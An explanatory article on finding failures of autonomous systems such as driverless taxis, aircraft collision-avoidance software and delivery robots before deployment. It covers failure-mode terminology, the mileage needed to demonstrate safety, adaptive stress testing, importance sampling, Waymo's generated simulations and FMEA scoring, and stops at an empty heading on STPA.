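# Finding the failures of autonomous systems before they happen, and whether it reduces accidents

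## What it means to find a failure before it happens

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, some aircraft systems, mobile robots and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Developers try to learn how such a system will fail before anyone depends on it. Much of this work takes place in simulation, where they can stage rare or extreme situations repeatedly without endangering anyone. The rationale is that finding a fault early lets engineers repair it before it causes an accident that hurts someone.

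The idea of finding failures before they happen is older than the self-driving car. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook on finding and fixing failures while a weapon system is in development, dates back to a 1981 edition. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and keep monitoring their vehicles in service (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

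### The terms, with one car as the example

A driverless taxi that works in a single city might approach roadworks where a crew has closed the right-hand lane with cones. If its software failed to recognise the cones as a barrier, the car would drive into the closed lane.

A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can behave unsafely, such as driving into a closed lane. Reliability engineers use the term in two slightly different senses. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) uses it for the manner in which an observer sees the failure occur, such as a truck axle breaking, while the Department of Defense uses it for the mechanism behind the failure. The difference matters for repairs. The taxi could enter the closed lane because its camera software misses cones in low light or because its map still shows the lane as open. An observer would see the same failure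 in both cases, but improving the camera software would not correct the map.

The car can fail without any part of it being broken. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) separates electrical and electronic faults from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the designers left something out of the specification or that the system is not capable enough for its operating conditions. If the designers didn't specify how to handle cones, the taxi may be following its specification exactly when it fails.

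A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) quotes a narrower definition from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic faults: a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The broader definition suits autonomous systems better because it clearly includes a taxi that works as specified but is still dangerous. Nolte and colleagues explain how a hazard leads to harm using the example of a pedestrian. Any car driving in public traffic might hit a pedestrian, but that hazard stays latent until the car behaves dangerously near one, for example by not slowing down. Harm follows only if nothing then brings the situation under control.

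An incident is an event in which something goes wrong but harm may not occur, such as the taxi entering the closed lane and stopping two metres short of the road crew. If the taxi strikes a worker, harm does occur and the event is an accident. The software made the same mistake in both cases and only the worker's position differed, so a count of failures can differ greatly from a count of accidents. The number of accidents also depends on what counts as harm. *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (2018) includes damage and loss along with injury, so a crushed cone might qualify.

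For that reason, accident risk here means how often accidents of a given severity occur per unit of use, such as injury crashes per million miles. Technical standards usually combine probability and severity into one quantity, but holding severity fixed prevents a drop in scraped bumpers from offsetting an extra death. Nolte and colleagues break the probability of harm into how often the fault shows itself, how long the system operates where somebody could get hurt, and how likely it is that the dangerous moment can be controlled. The taxi's accident risk can therefore fall without any repair if the taxi spends less of its time near roadworks. According to UN News, the UN rules require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, so a system can count as safe and still have accidents.

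Testers run scenarios, each of which describes a situation, its participants and how it unfolds. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) defines a scenario as related scenes joined in time, and argues that nobody can grade the danger of a hazard without pairing it with a scenario. For example, a vehicle that enters a closed lane at walking pace beside an empty site is a nuisance, but one that enters at 40 miles an hour while a crew is at work could kill someone.

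The operating limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a developer permits the system to run, and they determine which scenarios are relevant. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft UN rules, lists what a manufacturer has to describe: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. For the taxi, the limits might be the streets of one city, speeds up to 45 miles an hour, and any weather except snow. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that such a description becomes the basis for simulation and hazard analysis, which is why its completeness needs checking separately from the analysis that follows. If the taxi's limits cover darkness and rain but omit temporary lane closures, quite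 possibly nobody will ever write a test that includes one.

### From discovery to prevented accident

Suppose the taxi's developer claims that simulation prevented crashes at roadworks. That claim is true only if five things all went right.

First, the test must be able to represent the failure mode. A simulator that draws every cone clean, upright and well lit cannot reproduce a mistake that depends on dirty cones at dusk. Regulators know about this weakness. UN News reports that the UN rules require virtual testing tools to meet credibility criteria.

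A closed lane can vary in the spacing of the cones, the angle of the sun, the speed of the car behind and much else. Nobody can run every combination, so developers use search algorithms to choose which ones to try when looking for failures.

Engineers must also fix the failures the search finds, and they do not always do so. The Department of Defense sorts failure modes into those that will receive a corrective action and those that will not. It asks programme managers to state what share of the initial failure rate comes from modes they would address if testing revealed them. The taxi's developer may decide that one odd type of closure is too rare to justify delaying a release.

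A repair made in the laboratory also has to work in use. The handbook's measure of this is the fix effectiveness factor, the fraction by which a repair reduces the rate of the failure mode it addresses. In one worked example the factors range from 0.46 to 0.92, so even the best repair leaves 8% of the mode's original failure rate. The Department of Defense also cautions that engineers sometimes test an interim fix that differs from the production fix. The interim fix may appear to improve reliability, but engineers must test the production fix to find out whether it is adequate.

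Finally, the repair must not create a new danger as great as the one it removes. The National Research Council found that fixes made late in development often cause problems where one part of a system meets another, because engineers failed to identify all the effects of the change. For example, a taxi changed to brake hard for anything orange will stay out of closed lanes, but another driver will eventually hit it from behind.

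As a formula:

> accidents prevented = sum over failure modes of (expected accidents × chance of being found × chance of being effectively fixed) − accidents caused by the changes

"Expected accidents" are the accidents a failure mode would cause over a set amount of use, such as the fleet's next hundred million miles, if the developer released the system without fixing that mode. The chance of being found is zero for any failure mode the test cannot represent. The chance of being effectively fixed applies to modes the search has found, and depends on whether engineers make the repair and how well it works. A repair that removes half of a mode's accidents counts as one half.

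The numbers in the following example are invented. Without any testing in simulation, the taxi fleet would have 100 accidents over the period.

| Step | Accidents remaining in the calculation | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| All expected accidents | 100 | |
| From kinds the simulator can represent | 60 | 40 |
| From kinds the search finds | 42 | 18 |
| From kinds effectively fixed | about 34 | about 8 |
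| After subtracting new accidents from the changes | about 30 | 4 |

So the programme prevents about 30 accidents and about 70 still happen, even though none of the individual rates looks poor. The simulator can represent 60% of the problem, the search finds 70% of that, and the repairs remove 80% of what the search finds. A perfect search would raise the number prevented only to 44, because the simulator leaves out 40 of the accidents. Perfect repairs would raise it to 38.

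Unlike a simple count of the failure modes found, the formula weights each one by the accidents it would cause. In another invented case, the taxi has ten failure modes. Nine would cause one accident each, and the tenth would cause 91. A search that finds only the nine has found 90% of the failure modes, but these would cause only 9% of the accidents.

The closest published precedent for this calculation is in the Department of Defense handbook, which estimates a system's failure rate after repairs by adding three parts: the rate from failure modes that nobody will address, the rate that remains after imperfect repairs, and the rate from modes that testing has not yet revealed. One example uses computer-generated data for a system with 100 repairable failure modes. In 400 hours of testing, the system fails 42 times, or about once every 9.5 hours. Ten of those failures come from modes that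 will not be repaired, and the other 32 come from 16 of the 100 repairable modes. Accounting for repairs to those 16 modes raises the estimated average time between failures to about 22.5 hours. Also accounting for the undiscovered modes lowers the estimate to 14.8 hours. An engineer who left out the undiscovered modes would report that reliability had more than doubled, when the better estimate is a gain of a little over half.

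That allowance for undiscovered modes comes from the rate at which new ones were still appearing when the test ended. The method is sensible when the test resembles real use, but it cannot account for failure modes that the test cannot produce, and for an autonomous system in a simulator, those may matter most. The handbook's projections also assume that repairs introduce no new failure modes, whereas the last term of the formula allows for them. Both the projections and the formula assume that failure modes occur independently. If a crash requires both a missed cone and a late brake, and engineers repair both faults, the formula's sum counts that crash twice.

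The expected number of accidents is the hardest quantity to estimate. Once engineers have repaired a failure mode, nobody can count the accidents it would have caused. The number prevented also depends on what the developer would have done without the early discovery. If one crash at roadworks would have led to the same repair a week later, early discovery prevented that crash and perhaps a few more, rather than years of crashes. This can still matter a great deal if the crash would have been fatal.

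### Found, improved, safer

Developers and researchers often treat three different claims as one: that they found failures, that the system improved on the test, and that accidents fell. The taxi example, again with invented figures, shows how much these claims differ.

Suppose the developer's team reports 300 simulated runs in which the taxi drove into a closed lane. The team has found failures, but it does not yet know whether the real taxi would make the same mistake, or how often it would meet similar conditions on the city's streets.

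The team then changes the software and replays the 300 runs, and the taxi enters the closed lane in only six. This is evidence that the change had an effect. But the engineers could see those 300 runs while they worked, so the new software may handle them better than it handles closures in general. Testing it on new scenarios would be a fairer check. Sometimes the reported improvement is an estimate rather than a measurement. The Department of Defense distinguishes demonstrated reliability, which is based solely on test data, from projected reliability, which depends on how effective engineers judge their own fixes to be. It concedes that this judgement is often subjective.

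Showing that the accident rate fell requires counting accidents in real use and dividing by exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred. Showing that it fell because of the simulations also requires ruling out other explanations, such as easier routes or repairs that followed real crashes. The monitoring that the UN rules require should supply some of the data. Under the draft, as Sidley describes it, manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to refine their account of the hazards. These reports will show what went wrong on the road, but an outsider can tell whether anyone had foreseen it only if the manufacturer kept a dated record of the failures it had already found.

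### Where the disagreement lies

People disagree about how far failures can be anticipated. Some favour using algorithms to search for failures in simulation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides this work into finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Others favour systematic hazard analysis, such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which people reason from the design to what could go wrong. In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020), for example, experts derive hazardous scenarios from a vehicle's operating limits and possible malfunctions. Sceptics of both approaches argue that many failures cannot be listed in advance. They can cite Nolte and colleagues, who observe that automated vehicles operate in a practically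 open world, where developers cannot foresee every scenario.

They disagree on questions that evidence could in principle answer. One is whether the failures that appear in simulation match those in reality. Another is whether developers had foreseen the failures that later appeared in their deployed fleets, and whether the repairs lasted. The hardest is whether accident rates have fallen because developers anticipated failures or for some other reason. In the invented example, the dispute is largely about the figure of 60. A developer who believes the true number is closer to 95 has good reason to spend the next dollar on a better search, while one who believes it is closer to 20 would do better to tighten the taxi's operating limits, watch the fleet closely and repair failures faster.

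## The case for searching simulations for failures

Supporters of simulated testing point out that serious failures are rare. Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, but that was only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND. A driverless car with a similar record could run for years before its most dangerous faults appeared, and a developer who relied on road testing would learn of some only when somebody died. In a simulator, the developer can try thousands of variations of a dangerous moment overnight and replay any of them exactly after each change to the software.

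*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* adds that the alternatives are poor, because real-world tests can be too dangerous while a system is still in development, and mathematically proving safety often isn't feasible for a system as complex as a self-driving car.

### How far a test fleet would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance of no death. If each mile is independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ.

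Suppose the fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. A clean record over n miles would then be luck, with probability Rⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs that probability to be no more than 5%:

> Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

When F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the answer is close to 3 / F. For the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles. A fleet with the human death rate would average three deaths over that distance, with only a one-in-twenty chance of none.

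A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same hundred cars. Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet matched the human injury rate.

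*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes the RAND model, along with similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This does not affect the 275 million figure, because the formula above does not need that approximation. The criticism concerns RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. But a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about 43 deaths over that distance, and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only when there are more than 30 events. A better method might change the estimate somewhat, but it would not make the test practical before release.

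The same formula gives the mileage a developer might need to see a particular failure. If one failure mode kills somebody every 50 million miles on average, a fleet has to drive about 150 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is the strongest argument for searching for failures in simulation.

The argument is weaker for simulation in particular. Kalra and Paddock list simulation as one of several methods that could supplement road tests, along with mathematical modelling, pilot studies and focused testing of hardware and software. They also warn that even all these methods together may not establish a vehicle's safety before the public uses it. A simulated mile can replace a real one in their formula only if simulated deaths occur at the same rate as real ones, which depends on how well simulated failures match real failures.

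The rarity of failures can also be an argument for releasing cars sooner. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that wider use would give the cars more miles to learn from and make them safer more quickly. By February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) had reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, so a large commercial fleet can now reach distances that looked impossible in 2016. But those miles come too late for anyone who wanted to know before release whether the cars were safe. Waymo has presumably also changed its software many times along the way, in which case the total combines miles driven by different versions.

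### Three questions for a simulator

Most miles of random driving are uneventful in a simulator, just as they are on a road, so developers search for failures deliberately. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the search in terms of disturbances, meaning anything in the surroundings that can vary and affect the system, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator takes a sequence of disturbances, x, and computes what happens, f(x). The tester also needs a precise safety requirement, such as "the car never touches a pedestrian", and a model p(x) of how likely each sequence is in the real world.

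In these terms, the survey's three tasks are:

Falsification means finding any x for which f(x) breaks the requirement. The most likely failure is the x with the largest p(x) among all those for which f(x) breaks the requirement. The failure probability is the average of 1{f(x) breaks the requirement} when x follows p(x).

The expression 1{...} equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise, so its average is the share of runs that fail.

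For the taxi approaching roadworks, falsification might produce a run in which the cones are an unusual shade of orange, the sun is directly behind them and a lorry splashes mud on the camera at a critical moment. The engineers learn that the taxi can fail, but this combination may never occur. The most likely failure might involve only two missing cones at dusk, which would be a better reason to delay a release. The developer would learn from the failure probability how many closures in a million end with the taxi in the closed lane. Of the three results, only the probability can go directly into an estimate of expected accidents.

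A search for failures needs a measure of how close each run came to one. For collisions, a common measure is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the vehicle and the person or object it might hit. If the taxi passes a worker with 20 centimetres to spare in one run and two metres in another, neither run is a failure, but the first is closer to one, so the algorithm can keep adjusting the disturbances that produced it.

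These methods treat the system as a black box, observing what it does without analysing its internal workings. This lets a tester apply them to very complicated software, but a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist, although more sampling increases confidence.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it as a game in which a learning algorithm controls the surroundings and tries to make the system fail. One run goes as follows:

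1. The simulator starts from a fixed state, which includes the positions and speeds of everyone involved.
2. The algorithm chooses a disturbance for the next moment, such as a slight turn by another aircraft.
3. The simulator moves everything forward by one time step, with the system under test reacting as it normally would.
4. The algorithm receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Ordinary disturbances cost it little and strange ones cost it a lot.
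5. The run stops if the system fails or time runs out. A failure earns a bonus, while running out of time brings a penalty equal to the miss distance.

The algorithm repeats this thousands of times and gradually favours the choices that earned more. In symbols, where s is the current state and x the disturbance:

> reward = log p(x | s) at each step before the end;
> a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure;
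> −(miss distance) if it ends without one

The reward uses a logarithm because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. An algorithm that maximises its total reward therefore also maximises the probability of the sequence. Suppose a taxi fails after three mildly unusual events, each with a probability of 0.2, and also fails after a single freak event with a probability of 0.001. The first sequence has a probability of 0.008 and a total reward of about −4.8. The second has a total reward of about −6.9, so the algorithm selects the first, whereas engineers thinking about the worst case might well have pictured the freak event.

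#### Aircraft on a collision course

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system called TCAS. The researchers searched for a failure called a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

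The researchers had only a compiled copy of the software and could not see its internal state, so they had the search algorithm choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the algorithm could return to any promising moment by replaying them, and engineers could later replay the failure.

In one test, a search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft found a near-collision in 18. The encounters started from positions and speeds that were realistic but likely to lead to trouble. Random sampling found none in the same computing time on a laptop. In a separate test, three aircraft started out heading towards the same point, and the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

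These percentages are not accident rates, because the researchers chose difficult starting points and let an adversary control how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The other 82 two-aircraft encounters may have been safe, or the search may have missed failures in them. Many of the failures it found depended on behaviour that Lee and colleagues considered very rare, such as a pilot turning and descending at high speed, or initially manoeuvring against the system's advice.

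In one of the three-aircraft failures, the aircraft continued towards each other without gaining any vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs so that it does not direct both to climb. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and the software would then direct all three to follow the same climb rate. The development team told the researchers that it already knew of this problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. The search therefore gave the engineers no early warning of this flaw, but it did reproduce one they took seriously, which is evidence that such searches can find faults worth fixing.

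Finding a problem does not always lead to a repair. In another group of failures, two aircraft were flying level at different heights when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other, leaving too little time to respond. A designer could make ACAS X intervene earlier, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues regarded this as a trade-off to judge by how likely the sudden manoeuvre is.

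They also adapted the method to compare two systems, by rewarding the algorithm for flights in which one system failed and the other did not. In 2,700 starting encounters, the search found 28 flights, from 10 encounters, in which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS avoided it. With the roles reversed, it found 39 flights from 22 encounters. The higher count for TCAS agrees with much larger simulations that used random sampling, where ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. Because even a system that is safer overall can fail where its predecessor succeeded, developers could use the same approach to check whether a new version of their software has introduced a fault that the old one lacked.

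#### A pedestrian at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles an hour. At each time step, the algorithm chose two numbers for each pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. The model assumed that pedestrians usually keep the same speed and direction, so it penalised sharp turns more than small changes. A run that ended without a collision received a penalty of 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

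The researchers compared two search algorithms. Tree search builds a branching record of the choices it has tried and returns to the most promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose disturbances. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning | At fault |
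|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 | Pedestrian |

Deep learning found a more likely collision than tree search in all three scenarios. Koren and colleagues also report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but their figures support this in only two of the scenarios. In the other it needed 43% as many. The researchers also multiplied tree search's average steps per run by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. In the middle scenario, individual tree search runs averaged about 18,500 steps to reach a collision, far fewer than deep learning took.

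The middle scenario was also the most useful to an engineer. Its reward of −1.7 means the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. They walked towards the road at a steady pace and the car hit them. The driving software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb, which left it too little time to brake. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the area the software monitors beyond the kerb.

They deliberately used a simple driving model and say that it is not safe. Their experiment shows that the search can locate a fault and suggest a repair. A mature driving system would have fewer faults this obvious, and its remaining faults would be harder to find.

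### Unavoidable crashes and repeated crashes

In the other two crossing scenarios, the pedestrian turned towards the car and caused the collision. Critics can reasonably question how such a result helps a developer, since almost any vehicle will crash if the road users around it try hard enough to hit it. Making disturbances realistic only partly solves this problem. A search may also keep returning the same easy way to cause a crash.

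In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) accept both criticisms and change the reward to address them. To handle unavoidable crashes, they use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules written as formulas. These formulas give a minimum safe distance based on each vehicle's speed, reaction time and braking. For example, a car travelling at 25 miles an hour that reacts instantly and brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity needs about nine metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. Once a situation becomes dangerous, the rules specify what each party must do, such as braking at least that hard.

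The revised search counts a crash as a failure only if the car broke these rules for more than a chosen share of the run. Corso and colleagues trained one search with the original reward and another with the new one, then drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each. Most of the collisions found with the original reward were not the car's fault. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly for at least part of every collision run, and for more than a quarter of the time in most of them. In one example, errors in the sensor readings led the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

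This makes the results more useful for repairing software, though a crash can be avoidable even when the car is not at fault. The scheme counts the car's behaviour as improper only once a collision is imminent. A car that approaches a crowded kerb too fast and then brakes correctly might therefore escape blame, even if a careful human would have slowed down earlier. Such crashes count in the accident rate whoever was at fault, so a developer who wants fewer accidents has reason to keep a separate list of the crashes this filter removes.

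To deal with repetition, Corso and colleagues give the algorithm a bonus reward for finding a crash that differs from those it has already found. They divide each vehicle's or pedestrian's path into the same number of segments, take the average position in each segment, and measure how far apart the corresponding points are in two runs. The bonus increases with the average distance.

The search was tested with two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians crossing from opposite sides. In each case it returned 25 failures, where a failure could be either making contact or coming too close.

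| Type of failure | Original reward | With diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car moves too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Following car gets too close to the car ahead | 0 | 6 |

The original search found only one kind of event, typically a pedestrian walking up to a car that had already stopped. With the bonus, the same number of search iterations revealed two more kinds, both of which might indicate a fault in the driving software. The pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 results. The researchers tested the two changes separately and left combining them for future work.

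Measuring diversity by position is also limited because one software error can produce very different paths, and nearly identical paths can have different causes. The taxi with the faulty camera software and the taxi with the outdated map enter the closed lane by the same route, so an algorithm that compares only paths would discard one of the two faults as a repeat.

### Estimating how often a failure happens

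Adaptive stress testing can rank failures by likelihood, but it does not estimate how often a system will fail overall. In the aircraft study, Lee and colleagues give one near-collision a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This number is useful for comparing that flight with another from the same model, but it is not a rate of near-collisions per flight. The most likely failure may also account for only a small part of the total probability of failure if there are thousands of slightly less likely ones.

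The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to sample disturbances at their natural frequency and count the failures. When failures are rare, this takes an enormous number of runs. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the natural probability of a sequence and q(x) is the probability with which the tester actually generates it, the estimate from N runs is:

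> estimated failure probability = (1/N) × sum over all runs of 1{run fails} × p(x)/q(x)

If the tester makes a condition 1,000 times more common than it really is, each failure under that condition counts as one thousandth of a failure. On average, this weighting exactly corrects for the exaggeration, as long as the tester gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

In an invented example, dirty cones and low sun occur together at one lane closure in 10,000. The taxi enters the closed lane half the time under those conditions and never fails otherwise, so its true failure probability is 0.00005, or one closure in 20,000. With 1,000 runs at natural frequencies, the tester has about a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

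Now suppose the tester puts dirty cones and low sun into about half of the 1,000 runs. About 250 runs will end in failure. The tester weights each failure by 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is 0.00005, the correct answer. Its standard error is about 5.5% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 6.7 million runs to be equally precise.

The tester may exaggerate the wrong conditions. Suppose the taxi also fails every time it meets a closure in thick fog, which happens once in 5,000 closures. The true failure probability is now 0.00025, five times higher. But the tester has devoted half the runs to dirty cones and left fog at its natural frequency in the rest, so there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 runs includes fog. The estimate will then still be close to 0.00005, and its standard error will look just as small as before. More runs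 of the same kind would eventually reveal the mistake, but a tester who trusts the standard error has no reason to do them. The estimate also depends on p(x). If dirty cones and low sun really occur together ten times as often as the tester believes, the estimate will be wrong by a factor of ten however many runs there are.

The best-known application to self-driving cars is *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). The researchers used data on how people normally drive to train simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments, then corrected the results for the added frequency of those manoeuvres. Most moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash, and a learning algorithm learns very little from them, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined the critical moments together.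 They then drove a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks while feeding its software simulated traffic. They reported that their method evaluated the vehicle 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic, without biasing the result.

The thousandfold speed-up applies to estimating a crash rate in modelled traffic, whereas RAND's 275 million miles concerns deaths on real roads, so RAND's figure can't simply be divided by 1,000. Feng and colleagues made it much faster to get an answer from a traffic model, but the answer can be no better than the model. In *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng, two of the same researchers, argued that the scarcity of dangerous events makes driving software harder to train as well as to test.

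### Waymo's generated worlds

All these searches need a simulator that can represent the relevant situation. Simulators built from a company's recorded drives have trouble with anything its cars have never encountered, and their images can break down when the simulated car leaves the recorded route. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator that is meant to overcome both problems. The Waymo World Model is a generative model, which produces new scenes the way an image generator produces pictures. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, and trained it to produce the output of the car's cameras and of its lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

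Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead when it originally gave way. They can rearrange the road layout, traffic signals and other road users. And they can set the time of day, the weather or an entire scene by describing it in words. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers these simulations the most realistic because the scenes come from real places.

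The examples include a tornado, a raging fire, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a broken-down truck blocking the road, a car ahead carrying badly secured furniture, and encounters with an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Another scene shows a suburban cul-de-sac completely under water, with furniture floating in it. Waymo could therefore generate at least one kind of flooded street by February 2026. There was a robotaxi safety recall over flooding the same year.

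The flood scene shows what the simulator can draw, but Waymo does not report whether its driving software stopped at the water, how many versions of the scene it ran or whether engineers changed anything as a result. The water's depth and current matter more to a car than how the surface looks, and a convincing picture can get both wrong. The danger is also obvious in a cul-de-sac full of floating furniture, which makes it an easier test in that respect than a shallow-looking stretch of water across a fast road at night.

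Waymo states that its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds and that simulating the seemingly impossible prepares it for rare situations before it meets them on the road. The new model plausibly widens the range of failures that a search could find. But the announcement describes engineers prompting for scenes, and mentions neither an automated search for failures nor any probabilities for the scenes. Without probabilities, a test can show that the car fails in a flood (falsification), but not how much that failure adds to the accident rate. An outsider would need other information to judge whether engineers should work on the elephant or the flood first.

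## The case for having people analyse hazards systematically

Waymo can test its driving software in a simulated flooded cul-de-sac because an engineer thought to ask for one. A search algorithm likewise depends on the conditions and safety requirements that people give it. People who favour systematic hazard analysis think many accidents have causes that nobody wrote down, such as a missing requirement, interference between two parts that each worked, or a manager's decision to cut the staff who were supposed to catch mistakes.

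*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashed because its computer switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The landing legs vibrated as they unfolded, and their sensors registered a touchdown. Nothing had broken, but the software had no requirement to ignore the vibration. Engineers had also set the part of the program that checked for touchdown to start early, to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. A simulator would have shown the crash only if somebody had included the vibration, and anybody who thought to include it could have written the missing requirement without a simulator.

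### Failure mode and effects analysis

The older of the two main methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from the parts. A team goes through a system one component at a time, asks how each could fail and works out what would follow. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, set out five steps. For a small delivery robot that carries groceries along the pavement and has to use a pedestrian crossing, they might go like this:

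1. The team divides the robot into components, such as the camera that watches the pedestrian signal, the wheel motors and the radio link to a human supervisor.
2. It writes down what each component is for.
3. It lists the ways each component could fail, with causes and effects. Low sun might make the camera software read red as green, and the robot would then drive into moving traffic.
4. It scores each failure mode and ranks the list.
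5. It decides what to change, for example by adding a second camera.

The ranking in the fourth step uses a risk priority number:

> risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Teams usually score each factor from 1 to 10. A high detection score normally means that people are unlikely to notice the fault before it does harm. Here are two rows from the robot's table, with invented scores:

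| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera software reads red as green | Robot drives into moving traffic | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Wheel motor stalls at the kerb | Pedestrians have to walk round the robot | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

The two failures tie, even though the first could kill a motorcyclist and the second is a nuisance. Small corrections can make the ranking worse. If the team decides that both effects are slightly more serious than it first thought and adds one point to each severity score, the camera failure rises to 100 and the stalled motor to 120, which ranks the nuisance first.

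Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that this happens because the scores are ranks. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. On the scale that Sulaman and colleagues used for occurrence, 1 stands for a probability of 0.01% and 5 for a probability of 50%. A failure scored 5 is therefore 5,000 times as likely as one scored 1 but counts for only five times as much. Their detection scale, as printed, also gives higher scores to causes that existing controls are more likely to catch, which would move the best-controlled faults up the list.

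A team could instead estimate how often each failure will occur and how much harm it will do, as the formula for accidents prevented requires. But it would have little data for a new robot, which is probably why teams still use the scores. Even if the ranking is bad, the team still has its list of failures, and an engineer can still fix the camera. The more serious limitation for autonomous systems is that engineers using FMEA look for a component that malfunctions and, as Sulaman and colleagues point out, consider only one cause of an effect at a time.

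### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

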